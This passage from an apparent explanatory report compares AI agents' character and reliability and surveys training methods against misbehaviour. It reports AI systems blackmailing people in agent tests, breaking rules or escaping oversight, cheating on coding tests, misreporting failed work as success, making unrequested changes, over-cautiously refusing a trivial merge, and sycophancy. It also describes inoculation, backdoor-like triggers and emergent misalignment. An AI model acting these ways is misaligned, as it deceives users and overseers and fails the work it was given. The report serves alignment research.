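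In the most surprising data, a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma and asked for advice, for example on how far to loosen a rule requiring human approval for automated defences on a power grid. The model gave careful advice in ordinary conversation, without using tools.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Agents resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
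| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data achieved the best result with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens (short fragments of text). The model trained on it also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. Training on data that closely copied the agent tests was less dependable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such data, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

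The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and it wasn't enough for a conversation to be about ethics. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the starting point.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large collection of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written to resemble the test. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of this training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

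In another experiment, the researchers took ordinary chat exercises in refusing harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and made the system prompts more varied, but kept users' messages the same. Behaviour in the agent tests improved slightly but significantly faster than with plain chat exercises. Seeing tools during training may have helped the model apply its usual values when tools are present, although the varied prompts could also explain the gain.

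The researchers' preferred explanation is that advice and stories teach the model reasons and a general character, while examples of resisting temptation teach only an action. This is supported by a sabotage test in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though the trained character applied less fully to a different AI. But the researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

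A simpler possibility is that the model transferred a specific judgement about rules rather than a whole character. The advice conversations and the agent tests differ in format, but both are about whether to break rules or escape oversight for the sake of a reasonable goal. Conversations full of jokes or curiosity don't contain a comparable lesson about how an agent should act, so we can't infer that they would change its actions as much.

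The tests also cover only extreme failures. A model that never blackmails anyone could still edit the wrong file or claim to have read documents it skipped. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods probably don't reduce the risk that a model learns to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

### What training for work did to writing

Developers have also described an effect in the other direction, where preparing a model for work made its writing worse. Users complained that GPT-5.2's prose was unwieldy. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers that the company had prioritized coding and reasoning and let the writing suffer. He described this as a choice about resources rather than a permanent direction, and expected later GPT-5 models to write better than GPT-4.5.

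Altman directly admits a tradeoff, but a limited one. If he is right, the cause was the competition for staff and computing power described earlier, and devoting more of both to writing would fix the problem. His statement is not evidence that better coding itself damages a model's prose. Writing quality is only loosely related to exploratory character, since a model can write clearly without being funny or inventive.

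On April 16, 2026, Anthropic tried to make Claude Code less talkative by adding limits to its system prompt of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for final responses. Anthropic says this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt coding quality. It withdrew the instruction four days after adding it. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests during a later investigation found a 3% drop in quality for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

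A drop that small is easy to miss. If it meant a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%, a tester would need to run about 3,750 independent tasks with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ordinary testing could also miss a similar loss from a playful manner, so the lack of reported harm from the goblins is only weak evidence that there was none.

The episode is unusual because a company changed an agent's manner in a real harness and measured its work. It does not support the idea that a plainer style is always safer. However, the text between tool calls may contain plans and observations that the model uses in its next steps, so a strict word limit could remove useful thinking as well as change the tone. An instruction to drop jokes and compliments but keep the explanations might not have affected quality.

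### When a habit crosses over

How closely the training format resembles the agent's task doesn't seem to determine whether a habit carries over. Chat-based advice changed how agents behaved, but many refusals learned in chat failed once tools were available. Training on scenarios that closely matched the agent tests lowered misbehaviour by only seven points when the examples lacked good reasoning.

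The idea of a shared default character explains more of this. A habit that becomes part of how the model behaves in general can appear in any setting, and the documents about Claude's constitution were meant to change that general behavior. By contrast, a model might learn refusal mainly as a response to certain kinds of request in conversation, and a request that names a tool may look different enough to weaken the refusal.

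Work habits can spread at least as easily as verbal ones. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen learned under the helpful-assistant prompt to cheat on coding tests by passing the visible checks without solving the problem. It then cheated in 69% of cases under that prompt and just as often under others. The rate of a verbal habit, mentioning goblins, fell from 56% under the training prompt to 39% under others. It is therefore reasonable to worry that training could carry a bad habit into agent work, but the habit need not come from a lively personality.

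Whether a habit carries over probably also depends on whether anything in the new setting discourages it. Mentioning a goblin in a progress message doesn't break code, so a reward based on whether a program passes its tests wouldn't discourage it. Refusal is discouraged more, because the prompt may include instructions to use tools and finish the job. A conversational habit that made programs fail would lower the reward in coding exercises, so training would tend to remove it.

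If so, conversational habits should survive mainly in output that automatic checks don't cover. The agent's final report is an obvious example, because an agent can write a program that passes every test and still flatter the user or leave out a skipped step when describing the work. The warmth experiments, in which friendlier models more often accepted users' false beliefs, give some reason to look at final reports first. This is still a guess, since none of these companies has published a comparison of final reports from the same agent before and after character training.

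## What users say about the model families

In early 2026, many developers who worked with several companies' agents every day described Claude as quick, creative and pleasant but in need of watching, and OpenAI's Codex as dull and dependable. Users see long, messy tasks that benchmarks leave out. But they compare whole products, so their reports can't show that a pleasant or inventive character makes an agent careless.

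### A silly colleague and a reliable one

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, compared Claude Opus 4.6 to a coworker who is sometimes silly but funny enough to keep around. He compared GPT-5.3 Codex to "the weirdo in the corner that you don't wanna talk to", but who gets the work done.

Steinberger also said that Codex reads a lot of code before it changes anything, and may work for 20 minutes or more without responding after a discussion. Opus works more by trial and error, he said, and unless the user makes it plan first, it tends to rush into a fix that suits only one part of the program. He preferred Codex, although he thought it sometimes overthinks and that Opus can produce more elegant solutions for a skilled user. He also said that Opus had gone from really bad to really good at following commands,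 so its pleasant manner evidently didn't prevent it from improving.

Steinberger attributed the difference to post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. He thinks the companies gave models of similar intelligence different goals. That is plausible, but users can't check it. Even if he is right, Opus's haste may not come from its pleasantness, since training could have rewarded friendliness and quick attempts separately.

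Later that month, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. Fridman had already asked him on the podcast which companies he was considering. Steinberger had used Codex on an earlier project, so his preference probably came before the job, but he was not a neutral judge.

### Higher ceiling, higher variance

Every, a company that reviews new models and sells software and courses, reached a similar verdict in February. Its review, *GPT-5.3 Codex vs. Opus 4.6* (Shipper, 2026), found that Opus's best work was better than Codex's but that its results varied more. Opus built a feature for an iPhone app that Every's team had been working on, off and on, for two months. But it sometimes made changes nobody had asked for or reported success when it had failed, while Codex avoided silly mistakes.

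An agent can seem to have a high ceiling just because its results vary widely. Suppose two agents both average 70 points out of 100 and their scores follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the erratic agent and 5 for the steady one. Over ten tasks, the erratic agent's best score will average about 93 and its worst about 47, while the steady agent's will average about 78 and 62. A reviewer who remembers the best results would call the erratic agent more brilliant, even though the two are equally good on average. The verdict on Opus therefore doesn't establish that it was more inventive.

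Shipper mainly concluded that the two models were converging. Opus 4.6 had picked up the thorough, precise style of earlier Codex models, while Codex 5.3 had gained some of Opus's warmth, speed and tendency to act without asking. If each model can gain the other's strengths while keeping most of its own, the traits don't inherently conflict. But this is only a reviewer's impression, and Shipper still thought Opus was less reliable than Codex.

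The contrast also depended on how users wrote their requests. When the goal was vague, Opus explored and settled on a solution, while Codex guessed or stalled. Codex did very well when given a detailed specification.

Vaughan (2026), in *Sketchnote*, called Claude Code an "explorer" and Codex an "executor", based on three YouTube videos. In Vaughan's account, Claude might restyle the buttons to match when asked to update a dropdown menu. Codex would fix only the bug it was given, but it would also run the tests and check the code's style without being told to. Both agents therefore take initiative, and they may differ in whether they use it to change more of the product or to check their work, rather than in how much they take.

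### The labels change with each release

Later reviews didn't consistently describe Claude as exploratory, which suggests that the label doesn't apply to the whole model family. The table summarizes how reviewers described the main releases.

| 2026 | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6: quick, warm, creative, prone to unrequested changes | GPT-5.3 Codex: dry, steady, literal |
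| March | – | GPT-5.4: fast, opinionated, attempted a large redesign |
| June and July | Fable 5: thoughtful, slow; Opus 5: timid, verbose | GPT-5.6 Sol: direct, persistent |
| September | Fable 5.1: fast, friendly | GPT-6 Astra: attractive first results, unneeded additions |
| November | Fable 5.2: clearer, suited to the hardest tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra: occasional novel solutions, poor at judging what users want |

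The change began within a month. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper and Parrott (2026) found that GPT-5.4 won all their planning tests, but they criticized it for attempting a large redesign. Shipper had made the same kind of complaint about Opus in February.

Anthropic then released Fable, a line of models larger than Opus. Osmani's *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes Peter Gostev, who called Fable 5 a "wise owl" and GPT-5.6 Sol a "rottweiler" that holds on to a problem until it is solved. Gostev thought Fable was more intelligent but missed Sol when there was work to finish. By his account, Sol still had Codex's persistence, but Fable was nothing like the hasty, funny coworker Steinberger described.

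Opus changed even more. Reviewers had complained that it did too much without asking. Five months later, Vo (2026), in *My Surprising Verdict on Claude Opus 5*, described a timid, apologetic model that kept asking for reassurance. When she asked it to resolve a one-line conflict between two versions of some code, it replied that the branch might belong to someone else and that touching it could disrupt that person's work.

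Vo found the caution irritating, but on a shared project some owners would want an agent to check first. Her complaint shows a problem with using satisfaction to measure reliability, because an agent that asks the user before acting can score well for respecting scope on a benchmark and be called neurotic in a review.

By September, OpenAI had become the target of complaints about unrequested additions. Parrott writes in *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* that GPT-6 Astra tended to add text and interface elements that a task didn't need. When asked for a cozy island scene, it included a guided breathing exercise. Every's reviewers liked its writing and designs but preferred Fable 5.1 for complicated apps. In *Vibe Check*, their review of Fable 5.1, Parrott and Shipper (2026) had called the model fast and friendly, and the first Fable slow and hard to understand.

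OpenAI had advertised that Astra could take on new requirements and answer side questions without losing track of the main task. Every's complaint doesn't contradict that claim, because an agent can finish the main task and still add things to it. Claude also still added things. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored worse on FrontierCode, a coding test, at higher effort levels because it made extra edits that counted as errors.

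### The November releases

Reviewers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra. The complaint in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) is that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, so it often expands the task. Mowshowitz says most feedback was negative. He quotes Altman saying the company has more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

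The developer Theo Browne called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst release, according to 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report. But he also praised it for catching problems in code review that other models missed, and for occasional novel solutions. A test on his project to rewrite the TypeScript programming language's software in another language reportedly ran for seven days without progress. If these descriptions are right, the model is inventive and unreliable but not especially engaging. That would fit the suspected tradeoff between inventiveness and reliability, and would give no reason to blame the unreliability on a warm manner.

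Benchmark results make Astra look much more careful. It had the lowest cheating rate in the Gray Swan tests described earlier. Mowshowitz also quotes results from GDPx, a set of professional tasks built by the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Astra scored 37.6% on alignment and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. The firm attributes much of Astra's gain to asking permission before acting and protecting personal data.

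Both descriptions could be accurate, because adding an unwanted feature to a design is different from deleting someone's file or leaking a medical record. Astra may respect clear boundaries and still misjudge how much work the user wants. Mowshowitz suggests a less favourable explanation, that Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will reward, and the scores alone can't rule that out.

Opinions of a model also depend on the type of work it is used for. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Many people who publish model reviews are programmers, so they would mostly see Astra's weak side. The paper also called Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but overrated, which is a judgement about its ability rather than its character.

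Early comments on Fable 5.2 were mostly about when it is worth the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks and finds it little better than Opus 5.5 for everyday use. Anthropic's testers found that it communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models. These comments do not resemble the old description of Claude as the charming but careless family.

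### Judging the work without the names

Unlike most reviewers, Vo hid the models' names while she scored their work. She tested seven models on six jobs: product requirements, prototypes, wireframes, bug triage, coding as an agent, and the agent's voice. GPT-5.5 also scored the results. Vo says her scores counted for 70% of the final index and GPT-5.5's for 30%, but most of the published figures don't match that formula. The last column shows the index recalculated with that formula from the scores she reports.

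| Model | Vo's score | GPT-5.5's score | Published index | Index at 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77 | 88 | 78 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 89 | 77 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 90 | 76 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 85 | 69 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55 | 81 | 66 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 71 | 49 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 66 | 48 | 42 |

Sonnet 5 ranks second but would rank fourth under the stated weights. Vo may have scored only some of the jobs by hand and adjusted the weights for the others. Opus 5 comes first in both rankings, even though Vo hated working with it and one of the six jobs tested voice.

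Her reactions distinguish the three parts of exploratory character unusually clearly. She found Opus 5's style irritating and saw little initiative from it, but its prototypes impressed her most. If she had judged it only by the conversation, she would probably have missed how good its designs were. She still preferred Sol for live coding, where she had to read everything the model wrote as it worked.

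This is one person's taste on a small set of jobs, and Vo sells ChatPRD, a tool for writing product documents. The blind scoring reduces the influence of a model's reputation but can't remove it completely, because someone who uses these models every day may recognize their styles.

### Stating plans and reading first

The study of agent records by Zhao, Gao and colleagues seems to conflict with users' descriptions. In it, Claude models ranked high on stating plans and OpenAI's ranked low, but Steinberger said that Opus had to be pushed to plan and that Codex prepared thoroughly by default.

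This is probably because they mean different things by planning. An agent might say it will edit a settings file, make the edit, see an error, and say it will try another file. It would score high because it stated a plan before every action, but it is working by trial and error. An agent that silently reads 40 files and then makes one correct edit would state almost no plans. The records also leave out any planning in OpenAI models' hidden reasoning.

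Reviewers often mean instead the quality of the plan a model writes when asked for one. Darko and Rietbergen (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.5*, found that Fable 5 wrote better plans, but that GPT-5.5 carried out a detailed plan about equally well. GPT-5.4 had won Every's planning tests in March, so even this advantage shifted from one model family to the other between releases. Darko and Rietbergen wrote for Kilo, which sells coding tools.

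If an agent can write a good plan and still act hastily, a developer may be able to make it more careful without changing its character. Steinberger's remedy for Opus was Claude Code's planning mode, which changes the procedure but not the model's weights.

### How far to trust the reports

Most comparisons don't separate the effects of the model from those of its harness. Gradle, which makes software for building programs, gave Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same documentation bug and the same limit of 50 turns, but Fable ran in Claude Code and Astra ran in Codex, which also has different standing instructions. Both fixed the bug, though their results were quite different. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, so the test is weak evidence of how reliable either agent is.

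Price can also affect what users see. Steinberger pointed out that some people compared a $200 Claude subscription with a $20 OpenAI subscription, which was slower. At list prices, this is less of a problem for the top models, because Astra now costs the same per token as Fable 5.2 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). The same task can still cost different amounts on the two models, because they use different numbers of tokens.

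Opinions also change while the model stays the same. Steinberger suggested allowing a week to get used to a new agent. Users often love a new model and later complain that it has become less intelligent. He and Fridman thought it more likely that people get used to the improvement while their projects grow larger and messier. A user who then switches to a rival model may start a new project with it and credit the model when the work is easier because the project is new.

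Many reviewers have interests that could bias them. Every's subscription includes credits for the tools its staff use, and Osmani later wrote advice on choosing Claude models for Anthropic's developer blog. A report that goes against the writer's preference is more persuasive. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) admits to liking Claude and running an agent on Anthropic's models, but judges Astra a generation ahead at operating a computer. That comparison is about ability, though, so it provides little evidence about Astra's character.

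The number of people who agree can also mislead, because reviewers read and quote each other. Vaughan's account came from other people's videos, and Osmani had seen Gostev's comparison before endorsing it. Once people have heard that Claude wanders and Codex sticks to the task, they may notice the examples that fit and forget the rest.

Tests on real work can partly check what users report. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Users who find fault with a model that leads the benchmarks may therefore be noticing real shortcomings in its work. But since all six models fell short, the result doesn't show that any particular character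 caused the shortcomings.

### Codex's two personalities

Codex's personality setting allows the closest thing to a fair comparison in everyday use. A user can switch personality while keeping the same model, harness and price, which removes most of the problems with comparing Claude and Codex. According to Vaughan, the options are Pragmatic, the default, and Friendly. Steinberger said OpenAI added a more pleasant mode because people liked that manner so much, though he hadn't tried it.

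Vaughan claims that Pragmatic causes more errors, including failed software installations, broken interfaces and badly handled commands, and that switching to Friendly fixes many of them. If so, a warmer style would go with more reliable work, the reverse of the suspected tradeoff. But the claim is anecdotal, since Vaughan attributes it only to "community reports" and gives no error counts or controlled test.

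One possible explanation is that Pragmatic makes the model write less between tool calls and so leave out notes that would help with the next step, as may have happened when Anthropic put word limits on Claude Code. It is just as possible that people switched to Friendly after a bad run and then had an ordinary one, which would look like an improvement even if the setting had no effect.

Ordinary use also gives too small a sample to settle the question. Suppose Friendly actually failed on 15% of tasks and Pragmatic on 10%. Someone who tried 20 tasks in each mode would have a 23% chance of seeing fewer failures with Friendly, and might well recommend it on that basis. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need about 690 independent runs in each mode.

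A proper test would give both modes the same tasks in random order and hide the setting from whoever scores the results. It should count failed tasks, unrequested changes, and false claims in the final reports, because a friendly agent might finish just as often but be less candid about what it skipped. Even then, the result might not hold for an agent whose character was trained into its weights, since the test would only compare styles chosen by a setting.

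## Whether a disposition can be trained to depend on context

Codex's personality setting leaves the user to decide when an agent should be friendly. A more convenient model would adjust by itself, joking and offering odd ideas in conversation but working plainly and exactly when it edits files. If training could produce that reliably, companies would not have to choose between the two kinds of trait. Existing methods can make a model behave differently in different settings, but controlling which settings bring out a trait is much harder.

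### If-then patterns in people

People behave so differently across situations that psychologists once argued over whether personality traits were real. Mischel and Shoda proposed in 1995 that this variation can itself be part of someone's personality. One person may always be talkative with friends and quiet with managers, while another does the reverse. Their average talkativeness could be the same even though each has a different, stable if-then pattern.

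Whole Trait Theory, which builds on work by Fleeson from 2001, combines this with the older idea of a trait as an average. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) summarizes the theory as treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. The average is stable, but a person's state varies within the distribution depending on their goals, beliefs and feelings. For example, an extravert might be sociable among friends and forceful in a negotiation.

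The same idea helps distinguish adaptation from instability in a model. An agent that jokes in 40% of its chat replies and 1% of its coding messages, with similar figures each time someone repeats the test, has a context-dependent disposition. An agent that jokes in about 20% of messages on average in both settings, but swings between 0% and 60% from run to run for no apparent reason, is unpredictable. A tester who ran each setting only once could easily confuse the two.

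### Looking for the same patterns in models

Han and colleagues gave agents prompts describing a high or low level of one Big Five trait, then put them in four situations: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone. A language model rated the personality each agent showed. The high and low versions were easier to tell apart in small talk and the artwork task than in the dispute and the comforting task. The researchers interpret this as adaptation to each situation rather than inconsistency.

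The evidence for this is fairly weak. The input to the model that rated the conversations identified the task, which may have biased the scores. Simple word counts hardly changed across the four situations. Agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive-emotion words in each, and disagreeable agents scored 4.6 or 4.7.

Extraverted agents reached agreement more often than introverted ones in the artwork task (80% against 40%) but less often in the dispute (10% against 20%). An if-then pattern would produce this kind of reversal. However, every agreement rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests only ten conversations per condition. With samples that small, even a gap as large as the one between 80% and 40% would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

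In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked at the size of the changes instead. They gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, first without context, then in six places, such as a bar, and after six life events, such as losing a job. Without context, scores barely varied over five repetitions, so random variation is unlikely to explain the larger shifts seen with context.

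GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points, on a scale up to 60, in some of the places. The score of AutoGen, an agent framework running on the same model, fell by nearly 20 in several of them. Yu and colleagues call the small changes bounded adaptation and the large ones instability. But size alone can't distinguish adaptation from instability, since a large change could be useful if it were repeatable and made an agent more careful at work. AutoGen's change is worrying mainly because it made the agent less conscientious.

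The contrast suggests that the software around a model can greatly amplify its response to context. It doesn't show that AutoGen worked less carefully, because Yu and colleagues measured its questionnaire answers, and such answers did not predict how agents behaved in the records Zhao, Gao and colleagues studied. *PTCBENCH* also contradicts itself on whether stressful contexts help or harm reasoning.

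Its comparison with people is also doubtful, probably because rises and falls cancel out in the averages. Claude Sonnet 4's average shift after a divorce or job loss was close to the average for people, even though two of its traits fell by more than 12 points after negative events.

### Naming a trait so that training doesn't spread it

Suppose a company has thousands of excellent explanations written in a playful voice. Its coding agent should learn to explain well without picking up the voice, but ordinary fine-tuning would teach both. Two groups published a solution in October 2025 and gave it the same name, inoculation prompting. It works as follows:

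1. The developer finds a prompt that makes the model show the unwanted trait, such as an instruction to be playful.
2. The developer adds that prompt to the training examples and leaves the answers unchanged.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the result.
4. The developer removes the prompt before anyone uses the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this by training GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary lower case. The separation wasn't perfect, because the Spanish instruction also weakened the habit of using capitals.

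Tan and colleagues think the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. In line with this, prompts that described the unwanted behaviour worked, while a very similar prompt without the description did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) included a test relevant to warmth in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the user proposed a correct solution and the model praised it before working through the problem. Because the user was always right in these conversations, the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong.

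Most training prompts stating that the user was correct reduced this sycophancy. Prompts asking for gushing praise reduced the amount of praise but mostly failed to reduce the sycophancy. Different prompts therefore reduced the friendly manner and the false agreement, even though the model had learned both from the same examples. This suggests that a developer may be able to suppress one and keep the other.

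The method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Varying the prompt can also weaken the method. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on sycophantic data and scored the model from 0 to 100. It scored 94.1 without protection, 5.6 on average with one fixed prompt, and 41.1 with a prompt drawn at random from a set of three.

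### Which prompts bring the trait back

Inoculation mostly ties a trait to a prompt rather than removing it. This is a serious drawback if the trait is harmful, but it is close to what a developer wants when building both a playful chat model and a plain coding agent. Its usefulness to that developer depends on how often the trait appears without its prompt and which other prompts trigger it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their name, using a formatting instruction from the training data. Models trained without the inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten models trained with it did so at most 1% of the time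 when there was no system prompt.

Under the original training prompt, however, the rate was nearly 100%. Related prompts had inconsistent effects. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did up to 90% of the time, although they differed only in their random training seed. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some models. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

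Training a model on its own answers can help limit a trained behavior to its intended context. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt requesting them, then measured how often the models gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Under the training prompt, GPT-4.1 did so 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Under similar or opposite prompts, the version trained on its own answers gave no harmful or hostile answers. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

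Models can also learn to behave differently under a condition that nobody specified. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary chat mixed with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in normal conversation, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings.

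This suggests that mixing playful chat with plain coding examples could teach a model to behave differently in each. But the model may rely on superficial features, such as formatting, that don't match the distinction the developer intended. A coding agent might then become playful when it writes its final report in ordinary prose.

Even when a disposition is tied to an unusual trigger, related words can activate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms (2026)* used an invented token for a "quarantine" setting, so that no ordinary prompt would contain it. But the measure of misalignment rose from 0.21 with the default prompt to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for quarantine. Coding agents often work in sandboxes, so a harness could easily contain one of these words by accident.

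According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that revive a trait most strongly tend to put the model in an internal state close to the one it had under the training prompt. Similarity between internal states predicted how strongly a prompt would revive the trait better than similarity in wording did. Before releasing an agent, a developer could therefore measure how close the internal state produced by the harness's standing instructions is to the one produced by the playful training prompt.

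Even if a trait rarely appears where it shouldn't, the chance of it appearing grows over a long task. If each message has an independent 1% chance of showing the trait, an agent that writes 50 messages has a 39% chance of showing it at least once. A stray joke would be harmless, but a tendency to make unrequested changes would make the agent hard to trust.

### Showing the model both sides

Ordinary inoculation never shows the model an example of how it should behave without the prompt. To address this, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These make up only 5% of the data, but they are repeated until they account for a quarter of training. The method pairs the clean examples with many different prompts and keeps the inoculation prompt for everything else.

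They tested this on six combinations of model and traits. In one, which is close to the problem of engaging style, Llama 3.1 8B had to learn to state how confident it was from answers written in a poetic style. In all six, the unwanted trait leaked less than with ordinary inoculation, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. For poetic style, pairing the clean examples with a single ordinary assistant prompt caused more leakage than inoculating everything, but using varied prompts caused less leakage than using the single one.

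Together with the result from Grant and colleagues, this suggests keeping the prompt for the playful setting fixed and showing plain, careful work under as many other prompts as possible. Sorting mistakes raised leakage substantially when examples with the unwanted trait ended up in the clean set, but hardly changed it when clean examples received the inoculation prompt. A developer who isn't sure whether an example is playful should therefore treat it as playful.

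The improved method still leaves the trait available to anyone who asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues restricted it further by training the model to respond to a password. Every wrong or altered password they tried brought out much less of the trait than the correct one. A company could keep such a password out of its coding harness, although nobody has tested this with a playful character or a long task.

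### Steering during training

Preventative steering replaces the prompt with a persona vector. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's internal activity during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. As a simplified example, suppose training would normally raise a trait from 0 to 10. If the vector supplies 8, training only has to add 2, and the model stays at 2 when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 12, training has to lower the trait by 2.

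Grant and colleagues found evidence of both effects in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on strongly malicious answers, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for "evil". Preventative steering reduced the score to 33.3, and inoculation prompts reduced it to 31.6. When the model already had the trait before this training, steering lowered the final score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation lowered it by only 0.7. Steering looks more useful for a trait a model already has.

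Both methods also suppressed things the model was supposed to learn. When the same malicious answers were in capitals, a model trained without protection used capitals 99% of the time, versus 51% with steering and 55% with inoculation. Stronger settings blocked nearly all the malice, but blocked the capitals too. A developer trying to keep playfulness out of an agent might likewise lose some of the good explanations that came with it.

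Tang, Murillo and colleagues found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) that much more of a trait can remain. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained at the strongest steering setting, and how often the models carried out harmful requests on the HarmBench safety test without and with that steering.

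| Trait | Model | Trait remaining | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 91% → 6% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. The change in refusals was mostly beneficial here, perhaps because the hallucinated training data had damaged refusals and steering limited the damage. MMLU scores moved by about two points at most within each series of settings, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the change. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences for sycophancy are unreliable.

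Preventative steering is meant to keep a trait out of the model in every context, so it doesn't by itself make the trait depend on context. A developer could use it to train a plain model and then add a playfulness vector only in chat. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Rewards that apply under one prompt

A developer using reinforcement learning can reward playfulness only when a particular system prompt is present. OpenAI did this for its Nerdy personality, and the goblins spread anyway. A more complete design would also discourage the habit in agent work, using two rewards:

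reward in chat = quality of the answer + b × playfulness

reward in agent work = quality of the work − c × playfulness

When c is zero, a playful agent isn't penalized as long as it finishes the task. A positive c gives the model different feedback in the two settings. Setting c too high could discourage useful notes between tool calls, because a scorer might mistake them for chatter. No published experiment seems to have measured how much such a penalty reduces leakage, or how large it would have to be.

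The nearest evidence comes from using inoculation in reinforcement learning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation prevented 75% to 90% of the broad misalignment caused by learning to cheat in a company's real training process. They also warn that the inoculation prompt can make a model try more of the unwanted strategies during training. A prompt that calls for playfulness might likewise make the model try more playful behavior, which the reward could then strengthen.

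Inoculation also needs a prompt that can already bring out the trait. When Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text in a cipher it couldn't yet write on request, inoculation failed to stop it from learning the cipher. This shouldn't be a problem for a playful style, which is easy to prompt, but it could be for subtler habits, such as a slight tendency to edit more files than necessary.

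### Instructions in the harness

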